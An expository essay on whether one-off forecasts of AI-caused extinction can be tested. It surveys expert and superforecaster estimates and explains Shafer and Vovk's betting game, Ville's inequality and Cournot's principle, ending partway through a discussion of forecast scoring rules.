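# Betting-Based Tests of One-Off AI Risk Forecasts and AI Safety Evaluations

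## One-off AI forecasts and the difficulty of checking them

People who study artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction, informally called p(doom). Counting how often it rains on days with a 30% forecast can show whether a weather forecaster is accurate, but this method doesn't work for p(doom) because extinction can happen at most once. Betting may offer a substitute. Someone bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, and large winnings count as evidence that the forecasts are bad. Statisticians use the same idea to test claims about AI systems while results are still coming in.

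### The numbers in dispute

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the Institute. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 12% for the AI experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Although the organisers paid participants for persuading one another, neither side had materially moved the other after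 four months of discussion, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

Researchers who work on AI disagree even more among themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

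Forecasts depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists estimates from named researchers that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Forecasts also depend on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the question came with example odds of rare events.

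Newer surveys have not closed the gap, but they show how much forecasts depend on assumptions about the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that data do not support such figures. This is true, since there is no dataset of AI-caused human extinctions and never will be. The figures may still be meaningful, but anyone who uses them should explain what evidence would count against them.

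In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question, word for word, to 241 large language models (the text-trained systems behind products like ChatGPT) from 33 developers, repeating every query five times. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers.

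This result is weaker evidence than 241 independent votes for 10% would be, because pooling judgments removes error only to the extent that the errors are independent. If a factory prints the scale on all its thermometers two degrees too high, averaging more of their readings will not remove the error. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, including published polls of AI experts. In Kauk's data, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also shape the answers when they train models to behave acceptably. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgments and may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

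The statistician Philip Dawid makes a more general version of this point in *On Individual Risk* (2018), where he writes that what to make of several experts who state the same probability depends on how much information they share. Suppose two experts both started at 1% and moved to 10%. The second expert adds nothing if both saw the same evidence, but if they saw separate evidence, a listener who trusts both should end up well above 10%. Their agreement alone therefore doesn't determine the pooled estimate.

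Copying does not as easily explain why the study's more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk considers whether models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, and says the data are consistent with this but do not show it. Even if they were, agreement would still only measure how close the forecasts are to one another, because the calculation does not include the event itself.

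The tournament's organisers faced the same difficulty with humans. Because no outcome was due before 2100, they awarded bonuses partly for predicting other participants' answers. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says they are testing this skill as an early indicator of reliability. Participants who were good at it gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The skill may correlate with accuracy about the world, but confirming this requires resolved outcomes.

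### What a probability can mean for one event

Judging whether 3% is a good forecast requires knowing what the number means. Dawid discusses many interpretations of probability, of which the most relevant here are frequency, physical tendency and personal degree of belief.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of trials in which an event occurs over a long run under identical conditions. Probabilities for coin tosses can therefore be checked by counting outcomes. Extinction by 2100 has only one trial, which is not yet over. Imagining many replays of the century and counting those that end in extinction may help some people picture the probability, but Dawid finds this "closer to science fiction than to real science" as a definition, because nobody can observe more than one universe.

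The usual solution is to count similar cases instead. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. A life insurer would estimate this from the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking and other characteristics. But the estimate depends on which characteristics the insurer uses. Adding more makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until Sam is the only member. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An individual case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which group is the right one.

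For Sam there is at least a sensible reference class to start from, but for AI even the broadest class is in dispute. One could count new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction so far, or human species, all of which have died out except ours. A sceptic may prefer to count past forecasts about AI, which have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Each of these classes has some relevance, but choosing between them requires knowing which features of the situation drive the outcome, and that is most of what the forecasters disagree about.

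A propensity is a physical tendency that belongs to a situation itself, such as arsenic's tendency to kill whoever swallows it. The philosopher Karl Popper championed this reading of probability, which can apply to single cases. Perhaps the world of 2026, with its laboratories, chips and laws, has a definite tendency to end in extinction by 2100, but that tendency would be hard to measure. People know about arsenic because it has killed many people, and Dawid notes that there is little guidance on assessing a propensity except by going back to frequencies. The philosopher David Lewis held that anyone who learns the true chance of an event should adopt it as their own probability. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has no way of learning the chance. A forecast could therefore match the true propensity without anyone being able to check it. With AI, the propensity may also change,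 because forecasts of AI progress attract money, talent and regulation, and so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, help shape the trajectory they are meant to predict.

That leaves personal probability, which is one person's degree of belief given the information they have. In Dawid's account, its standard meaning is the odds at which that person would be willing to bet. This is the most natural way to read the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, but it also makes those forecasts hard to fault. Two people with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake, and the outcome may not show whose was better. Days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama described the decision to send them as "a 55/45 situation". People knew by then that bin Laden had been there, but that didn't show whether 55% had been the right probability.

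Still, personal probabilities do allow some checks, and one of them doesn't require knowing the outcome. Suppose a person will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to their probability for it. Grace and colleagues also asked a narrower version of their survey question, about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI, and got a further 661 answers. The median was 10%, against 5% for the wider question about AI advances of any kind. If someone traded at both prices, a bettor could buy the wide ticket from them for 5 cents and sell them the narrow one for 10. The wide ticket pays whenever the narrow one does, so the bettor would gain at least 5 cents whatever happened. These are medians over groups, so no individual researcher need have held both probabilities. But the example shows that betting can expose a fault in a set of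 probabilities without knowing the true ones. The check is limited, because someone whose probabilities are consistent can still be badly wrong about the world.

The other check uses a forecaster's record. Over many forecasts, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Dawid stresses that this check compares forecasts with what happened, not with "true probabilities", which he denies exist. If the record is bad, listeners have good reason to discount the next forecast. For AI, however, the record covers other kinds of events. Sarma and colleagues note that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts, and that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how to weight experts against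 superforecasters. The near-term record does not settle this either, since the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

### Odds, fair bets and likelihood ratios

If a personal probability is an offer to bet, the natural response is to accept it. The arithmetic is easiest to see on a question that will be settled within people's lifetimes. The Institute's 2026 panel forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028.

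A probability of 25% means odds of 3 to 1 against, since the forecaster considers "no" three times as likely as "yes". At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 on "yes" costs 25 cents. The buyer gains 75 cents if the restriction comes and loses 25 cents if it doesn't. Weighting each result by its probability and adding them gives an expected value of 0.25 × 75 − 0.75 × 25 = 0. A bet is fair under a given set of probabilities when its expected value is zero, so this bet favors neither side by the forecaster's own numbers.

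A bettor who thinks the chance is 50% expects a profit of 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25 = 25 cents from the same ticket. If the bettor divides $1 according to this belief, the bettor puts 50 cents on "yes", which buys two tickets at 25 cents each, and 50 cents on "no", which buys two thirds of a 75-cent ticket.

| Outcome | Forecaster's probability | Bettor's probability | What the bettor's $1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
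| Restriction by 2028 | 25% | 50% | $2.00 |
| No restriction | 75% | 50% | $0.67 |

In both rows the last figure is the bettor's probability divided by the forecaster's. This is the likelihood ratio, which statisticians use to measure how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. The bettor considers a restriction twice as probable as the forecaster does, so the bettor's money doubles if one occurs. The bettor's final sum, after betting at the forecaster's odds, therefore measures the evidence for one view against the other. If the forecaster is right, the expected final sum is 0.25 × $2 + 0.75 × $0.67, which comes to the original $1. A bettor can't expect to profit when the odds are correct, so one who makes a large profit has either been lucky or found an error in the odds.

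Doubling a bettor's money once is weak evidence, and no one could collect on a winning bet on extinction. Can betting still make forecasts of a one-off AI catastrophe accountable, so that a bad forecaster visibly loses something while it still matters? And do the statistical tests built from such bets work for evaluating AI systems when results arrive one at a time and evaluators want to stop as soon as they have seen enough?

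## The betting game that gives a forecast its meaning

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who developed game-theoretic probability, extend the single bet at a forecaster's odds into a game that can continue as long as someone keeps making forecasts. It has three players. Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality determines the outcome. Skeptic's money is imaginary, and its growth measures the evidence that Forecaster's probabilities are bad.

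### Three rounds of play

Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, gives each round these steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability for every possible outcome of some event.
2. Skeptic chooses a betting score for every outcome, which is the factor by which capital will change if that outcome occurs. No score may be negative, and the average score, weighted by Forecaster's probabilities, must be exactly 1.
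3. Reality announces the outcome.
4. Skeptic multiplies the capital by the score for that outcome.

In symbols, if P(y) is Forecaster's probability for outcome y and f(y) is Skeptic's score for it, then Σ f(y)P(y) = 1, and Skeptic's new capital is the old capital times f(y) for the y that occurs. This equation makes the bet fair according to Forecaster's own probabilities. Since no score is negative, Skeptic can lose everything but can't go into debt. If Skeptic doesn't dispute a forecast, Skeptic can avoid betting on it by choosing a score of 1 for every outcome.

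*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes the same bet on yes-or-no events in terms of tickets. Skeptic buys s tickets at the forecast price p, and Skeptic's capital changes by s × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative s means selling tickets, so Skeptic can bet for or against the event.

Suppose Forecaster gives probabilities for a coding test, a committee vote and the weather. Skeptic disagrees with each one and, as in the earlier $1 bet, sets each score by dividing Skeptic's probability by Forecaster's.

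| Event | Forecaster | Skeptic | Scores | What happens | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI model passes a coding test | Yes 20%, no 80% | Yes 40%, no 60% | 2 or 0.75 | It passes | 2.00 |
| A parliamentary committee approves a bill | Yes 90%, no 10% | Yes 60%, no 40% | 0.67 or 4 | It approves | 1.33 |
| Rain in Geneva on Sunday | None 50%, light 30%, heavy 20% | None 20%, light 20%, heavy 60% | 0.4, 0.67 or 3 | Heavy rain | 4.00 |

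The final capital is 2 × 2/3 × 3 = 4. Each round contributes a ratio, and ratios from unlike events can be multiplied, so nobody has to average the coding test with the weather or find a class of events that includes both. Skeptic's mistake about the committee also counts, since Skeptic lost a third of the capital on it.

Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) takes this freedom further with an imaginary weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast the amount of rain, the temperature at 10 a.m. or something else. Skeptic can't plan ahead, but can still decide how to respond to each day's offer. If Skeptic starts with $1, never adds to it, and has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster.

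Skeptic can play without a worked-out theory or even an opinion, because any scores that satisfy the averaging condition are allowed, including ones chosen on a hunch. But a Skeptic who holds rival probabilities has good reason to bet in proportion to them, as in the table. Against the 20% forecast, staking everything on "yes" gives a score of 5 or 0, which averages 2 if Skeptic's 40% is right. The scores in the table average only 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.25, but with the bolder bet a single "no" ends the game. Over fifty such rounds with twenty "yes" outcomes, the table's scores turn 1 into 2²⁰ × 0.75³⁰, or about 187, while staking everything leaves Skeptic with nothing. Because scores multiply, their average logarithm determines long-run growth, and Skeptic maximises the expected logarithm by setting each score to Skeptic's probability divided by the forecaster's. John Kelly made this point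 about gambling in 1956, and Shafer applies it to statistical tests.

### Keeping honest accounts

Drawing conclusions from Skeptic's capital requires a principle beyond the rules for how it grows. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, gives one that he calls the fundamental principle for testing by betting. Bets against a forecaster discredit the forecaster to the extent that the final capital is large, provided that Skeptic began with one unit and never risked more than that. The test treats probabilities only as forecasts, whether they are someone's beliefs or the output of a physical model or a neural network. Shafer doesn't derive the principle from a theory of what probabilities are.

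Most of what Shafer adds to the basic game is bookkeeping. Skeptic may not bring in fresh money after losing. Someone who opens several accounts against the same forecaster must report them all together, as total final capital divided by total initial capital. *The Language of Betting* gives the example of a scientist who tries 20 slightly different chemicals and finds an effect at the 5% significance level only on the last try. In betting terms, the scientist bet $1 on each of 20 gambles that pay $20 with probability 5%, and won only the last. Counting only the winning bet gives a score of 20, but the scientist spent $20 to get $20, so the true score is 1.

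Shafer also requires Skeptic to report the final capital, not the highest level reached along the way. A Skeptic who reaches 100 and then loses most of it must report what is left.

The result depends on what the tester knows. A clerk who has already seen the committee's votes can easily win money from a forecaster who hasn't. Shafer accepts this because the test is meant to judge forecasts relative to the tester's knowledge and skill. The clerk's winnings show that someone with the clerk's information could have made better forecasts, which may be a poor reason to criticise a forecaster who didn't have it.

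### Ville's inequality

Skeptic may also win by luck. Suppose Forecaster is as good as possible, in the sense that Reality draws every outcome with exactly the stated probabilities. The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out how often Skeptic can still get rich. For any number c of at least 1,

Pr(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

The proof uses only the facts that Skeptic's capital is never negative and that every bet is fair. Since the scores in each round average 1, the expected capital after a round equals the capital before it, which makes the capital a martingale. Skeptic starts with 1, so the expected capital after any number of rounds is also 1.

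Now suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as capital reaches c. Not betting is also fair, so the expected capital after N rounds is still 1. Let q be the probability that Skeptic has reached c by then. Skeptic holds at least c in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so the expected capital is at least q × c. Therefore q × c ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/c. This is true for every N, so the chance of ever reaching c is also at most 1/c.

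Against a perfect forecaster, Skeptic therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. These bounds don't depend on the number of rounds, the type of event or how cleverly Skeptic bets. In the three-round example, Skeptic ended with 4, which isn't enough reason to dismiss the forecaster because it can happen against a perfect one up to a quarter of the time.

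The inequality covers the highest capital Skeptic ever reaches, whereas Shafer counts only the final capital. These are compatible if Skeptic sets a target, because a Skeptic who decides beforehand to stop at 100 can keep the 100. But a Skeptic who sets no target and later reports the peak as a score is claiming a sum that only someone who knew when to stop could have kept. Vovk adds that whoever records the outcomes must record all of them, by a procedure fixed in advance. Otherwise, Skeptic could beat any forecaster by leaving out unfavorable rounds.

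### From small probabilities to evidence

Ville's inequality is a theorem, and by itself it isn't a reason to stop trusting Forecaster. If Skeptic reaches 100, Forecaster can reply that something with a chance of 1% or less has happened, as such things sometimes do. Concluding that the probabilities are wrong requires a further principle, which Shafer and Vovk trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. According to Cournot's principle, an event of small probability, named in advance, will not happen. If it does happen, it discredits the probabilities. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) gives a corresponding account of meaning, in which the content of a probabilistic theory is whatever it predicts with high probability.

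An obvious objection is that improbable things happen constantly. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, gives the example of a fair coin tossed 100 times. Every possible sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a million trillion trillion, so whatever sequence comes up is extremely improbable. If that were enough to refute the claim that the coin is fair, every possible result would refute it.

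The words "named in advance" deal with this. Nobody wrote down the sequence before the tosses. If someone had, and had got it right, that would have been excellent evidence that something was wrong with the coin. Shafer points out that a bettor can't overlook this requirement, because bets have to be placed before the result.

Cournot's principle is then a special case of testing by betting. If Skeptic stakes all the capital on an event with probability α, the score is 1/α if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A standard significance test at the 5% level is a bet of this kind, with a score of 20 or 0. Conversely, Skeptic can name the event "Skeptic's capital will reach 100" in advance, and Ville's inequality caps its probability at 1%. Vovk therefore describes his martingale interpretation of probability as a betting version of Cournot's principle.

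Every conventional test of Forecaster's probabilities has a betting counterpart. Suppose a statistician plans to reject a set of probabilities if some event with probability below ε occurs. Vovk and colleagues cite a theorem of Ville's showing that Skeptic has a strategy whose capital eventually stays above 1/ε whenever that event occurs. Skeptic also doesn't have to make all-or-nothing bets, and so can report modest evidence as modest.

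### How much capital is enough

Reporting evidence by degrees requires some agreement about what the degrees mean. Vovk suggests using a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When the hypothesis being tested is a single set of exact probabilities, such as Forecaster's, a Bayes factor is essentially the same as a betting score.

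| Skeptic's capital | Evidence against Forecaster |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| 1 to 3.16 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

The boundaries are powers of the square root of 10. They are conventions, and Shafer has used looser ones, under which a score of 5 may merit attention and a score of 100 or 1,000 may be conclusive.

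Readers who know p-values may find the scale lenient. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and scientists often treat 5% as the threshold for a finding. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) uses Jeffreys's rule of thumb to equate a p-value of 5% with a score of only about 3.16, and a p-value of 1% with a score of 10. These scores are lower than 1/p, which would give 20 and 100, because 1/p is what Skeptic would have won by staking everything on the best possible threshold, which nobody can know until the result is in. A real bettor has to choose beforehand and will usually make less.

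Even so, the lower labels seem generous. The 4 from the three-round example counts as "substantial" evidence, although luck alone could produce it up to a quarter of the time. The "decisive" label is safer, since a perfect forecaster has at most a 1% chance per game of facing evidence that strong.

A capital below 1 (the bottom row) is no evidence against Forecaster, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were good, because Skeptic may have bet badly. Vovk compares this with ordinary hypothesis testing, where statisticians can often justify rejecting a set of probabilities but seldom accepting one. Forecasts become credible when serious Skeptics with a variety of strategies have tried to beat them and failed.

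### Willingness to bet and the claim that betting won't pay

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of personal probability as a willingness to bet in the 1920s and 1930s, long before this game. They required a person's betting rates to be coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those rates guarantees the person a loss. A set of bets that does guarantee a loss, like the pair of tickets on the two survey medians, is called a Dutch book.

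Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster in Bergen, one of Europe's rainiest cities, announces a 1% chance of rain and a 99% chance of none every morning. These probabilities add up to 100%, so no Dutch book is possible. But a Skeptic who bets as if the chance of rain were 50% multiplies their money by 50 if the first day is wet, and by 2,500 if the second is too.

On the martingale interpretation, the Bergen forecaster's 1% is a claim that nobody who bets at those odds will multiply their money by a large factor. This is a claim about the world rather than about the forecaster's willingness to gamble, and two wet days are enough to make it look very doubtful. As Vovk says, coherence is one ingredient of this interpretation, but it doesn't by itself connect forecasts to reality.

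The stakes also matter less on this account. A real gambler may refuse a fair bet because they are poor, cautious or bored. Shafer's bettor can use play money, or an amount too small to care about, because the purpose is "merely to make a point". The forecaster doesn't have to want to bet either. Vovk thinks forecasters should ideally say what would make them accept that their forecasts had been bad, but observes that they rarely do. He offers the martingale interpretation as the default for those who don't.

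A follower of de Finetti could object that the two accounts are not so different. Someone whose successive forecasts all come from one coherent set of probabilities can apply Ville's inequality to their own numbers. They must then be at least 99% confident that a given betting strategy will never reach 100 against them. Dawid, who holds a personal view of probability, makes a similar argument about calibration, the match between forecasts and observed frequencies. He shows that coherent forecasters must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. If the forecasts turn out not to be calibrated, the forecasters were certain of something false, and Dawid takes this to discredit them.

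I think this objection is right about the mathematics, but Dawid's last step goes beyond coherence.

Appleby describes someone who is absolutely certain that a coin is fair and still believes it after 1,000 heads in a row. He says this person is not being inconsistent, since a run of heads is as probable as any other sequence of the same length. A Skeptic who had bet throughout as if heads had a 60% chance would by then have multiplied their capital by 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰, an 80-digit number. Concluding that the believer should eventually give up this belief requires Cournot's principle or something like it, which coherence doesn't supply.

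### Can a single event have a probability?

Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether it makes sense to give a probability to an event that can happen only once. Dawid divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which attach probabilities to collections of events, and "individualist" ones, which attach them to single events. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said humans were "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, meaning a probability of at least 95%. Because there is only one climate record to explain, Dawid concludes that any reading of such a number has to be individualist. The same applies to forecasts of human extinction, which can happen only once.

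Appleby goes further and argues that every applied probability is about single cases, including those that seem to come from frequencies. To estimate a coin's chance of heads from 100 tosses, a statistician assumes that the chance was the same on every toss, which implies that each toss has a chance of its own. The assumption matters because most people would consider the frequency meaningless if the experimenter had kept changing the way of tossing without recording it. Pollsters face the same problem when they try to give every respondent an equal chance of supporting a given party.

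The game fits this argument well because Forecaster gives a probability for each event separately and Skeptic can challenge each one. It also fits Appleby's account of how evidence works. He imagines a machine that displays a random 20-digit number. A sound machine is equally likely to display any number below 10²⁰, but machines from a faulty batch only display numbers below 10¹⁰. Someone presses the button once and sees ten leading zeros. That exact number was very improbable either way, but it was 10¹⁰ times more probable if the machine is faulty. A Skeptic who had bet on the faulty-batch hypothesis beforehand would have multiplied their capital by 10¹⁰ in a single round.

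Appleby adds a complication that also applies to the game. Suppose the manufacturer made 10²⁰ machines and only one was faulty. If someone pressed the button on all of them, about 10¹⁰ sound machines would show ten leading zeros, so a machine that shows them is almost certainly sound. If one machine in a thousand was faulty, a machine with the same display would almost certainly be faulty. Skeptic's capital, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 10¹⁰ in both cases. Turning it into a probability that Forecaster is wrong also requires a judgment about how plausible the error was to begin with.

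At the other extreme, Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, restricts probability to experiments that people can repeat under the same conditions, at least in principle, and whose relative frequencies stabilize as the trials accumulate. He argues that scientists always check a probability by counting, and that stable frequencies are less common than people assume. For example, physicists can make oil droplets "walk" across a vibrating film and measure how often a droplet passes through a given region, but slight changes in the vibration or the droplet's size can make the frequencies shift or disappear. Frequencies that depend on human affairs are even less stable. The share of days on which a hospital ward has a certain number of patients may drift when a new vaccine arrives, and Vervoort would call it at best a "quasi-probability". He thinks it "makes no sense" to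 speak of the probability that a dictator will start a world war, although one might have a subjective sense of how likely it is.

By this standard, the tournament's 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI are not probabilities. Vervoort is right that no experiment could measure them, and if a probability has to be a physical property like the temperature of a gas, the game doesn't measure it either. But he restricts probability this way because he considers untestable notions unscientific, and the game can test forecasts of events that can't be repeated. The coding test, the committee vote and the storm in Geneva had no common conditions to repeat, and the capital of 4 was still a meaningful result. Kolmogorov, whom Vervoort cites as an ally, also stated what is essentially Cournot's principle, without naming it. He wrote that if an event's probability is very small, one can be practically certain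 that it won't occur when the conditions are realised only once.

Vervoort's concern about stability is harder to answer. A good record is a reason to trust the next forecast only if the forecaster is still doing whatever made the earlier ones good. Vovk himself calls probabilities objective only when they come from written-down methods that have survived serious attempts to beat them, such as the rules for predicting colour blindness from the parents' genes. He hesitates to say the same of probabilities from individuals or groups, because the quality of their predictions could drop suddenly for all kinds of reasons. That hesitation applies to most forecasts of AI catastrophe, since they come from people.

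Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably reduced her case to a gene mutation and looked up a rate in a table. As with the insurer's estimate for Sam, different features could have given another figure, and so could a different table.

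Höltgen thinks such numbers are useful when they are calibrated over a relevant set of events, so that the forecasts add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes someone 1 unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. They should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value, no other cut-off will give them less total annoyance over the period. This justifies the policy but gives little basis for judging whether taking the umbrella on a particular Tuesday was right. Höltgen therefore proposes that people judge policies instead of single decisions.

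The game supports Höltgen insofar as Skeptic's capital measures a forecaster's performance and not the correct value of any one number. But it can detect failures that calibration over a whole set misses. Dawid describes a place where it rains exactly every other day and a forecaster who always says 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a Skeptic who notices the pattern doubles the capital daily and has more than 100 times its starting value within a week. Höltgen agrees that calibration isn't the only thing to want from a forecast. He describes Shafer and Vovk's work as close to his own in spirit, though concerned more with testing forecasts than with using them.

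That difference matters for catastrophes. The game ignores how much anyone cares about an outcome, so it can't determine what to do about a 3% risk of extinction. Höltgen's account does cover decisions, but it is weakest for rare and grave ones. When a decision depends on only a few predictions, as in choosing a cancer treatment, he thinks we can't expect them to be calibrated and suggests more caution than usual. He also argues that a good record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction. If a method's forecasts are off by 0.2 on average across a large population of events, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 would show an error smaller than 0.05. This supports trusting a new forecast only if the event resembles a random draw from the same population, which is doubtful for human extinction.

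Dawid's own position lies between these views. He holds that a personal forecast of one event earns trust through the forecaster's record, which can include forecasts of dissimilar events. The record can't determine the right probability for any single event, however, because his results concern the infinitely long run, and changing any finite number of forecasts wouldn't affect those results. The betting game doesn't need an infinite run, because Ville's inequality applies after any number of rounds. Shafer's principle explicitly allows a forecaster to give a probability for just one event, and Skeptic can bet against that single forecast.

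## What one outcome can show about one forecast

The rules of the game limit how much Skeptic can win from a single forecast. If Forecaster gives an event probability p and Skeptic stakes everything on it, Skeptic's score is 1/p if the event happens. This is the highest possible score in that case, because scores can't be negative and must average 1. Likewise, the highest possible score if the event doesn't happen is 1/(1 − p).

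| Forecast | Highest capital if the event happens | Highest capital if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 263 | 1.004 |
| 3% | 33.3 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 10 |

The top two rows are the median forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts for extinction from AI by 2100. If extinction happens, a Skeptic who bet on it will have won a large amount, but nobody will be alive to collect it. Survivors can collect only the amounts in the last column, which barely exceed 1 for low forecasts.

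If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and humanity survives, Skeptic ends with at most 1.11. This is almost no evidence against the forecast, since survival would follow a correct 10% forecast nine times out of ten. Skeptic can reach 20 on survival only if the forecast is at least 95%, and 100 only if it is at least 99%. Survival would therefore count decisively against Roman Yampolskiy's 99% forecast, but only if the forecast comes with a deadline.

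Bolder betting can't exceed this limit. A rival who was certain of survival, and right, would beat the 10% forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 100/90, the same 1.11. The tournament's two groups are even harder to separate, because human survival to 2100 would favour the 0.38% forecast over the 3% forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

The tournament's question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity is different, because most people could live to see the result. If the catastrophe happened, Skeptic could have up to 8.3 against the experts' forecast of 12% and up to 47 against the superforecasters' 2.13%, which is very strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. If it didn't happen, Skeptic could have at most 1.14 against the experts and 1.02 against the superforecasters. A single outcome can therefore discredit a low forecast of disaster only if the disaster happens.

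Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome would show that a 30% forecast of doom was wrong. In the betting game, the answer is close to "none", because survival would multiply Skeptic's stake by at most 1.43. *Not Even Wrong* also claims that no outcome could settle a disagreement between someone at 95% and someone at 50%, which goes too far. Survival is ten times as probable under the 50% forecast as under the 95% forecast, so it would be strong evidence for the 50% forecast.

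### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on these forecasts. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event can be meaningful, a practice he defends in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they object to using such a probability as the justification for a policy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may not believe in the danger, and it owes them an explanation beyond the probability itself.

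Counting similar cases could justify a forecast's probability, but AI extinction has no obvious ones. A reliable theory could also justify it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact without having seen one, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI technology and its governance will develop.

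That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can't help because forecasters lose so little by overstating a small risk. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, a forecaster's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, and one forecaster says 1% while another gives the true figure. If the event doesn't happen, the first loses 0.01 and the second practically nothing. If it does happen, the first loses 4.6, the second loses 13.8, and anyone who said zero loses an infinite amount. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range.

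They also estimate how many forecasts it would take to catch someone who overstates small risks. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F's better logarithmic score is likely to show. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, each must make about a trillion.

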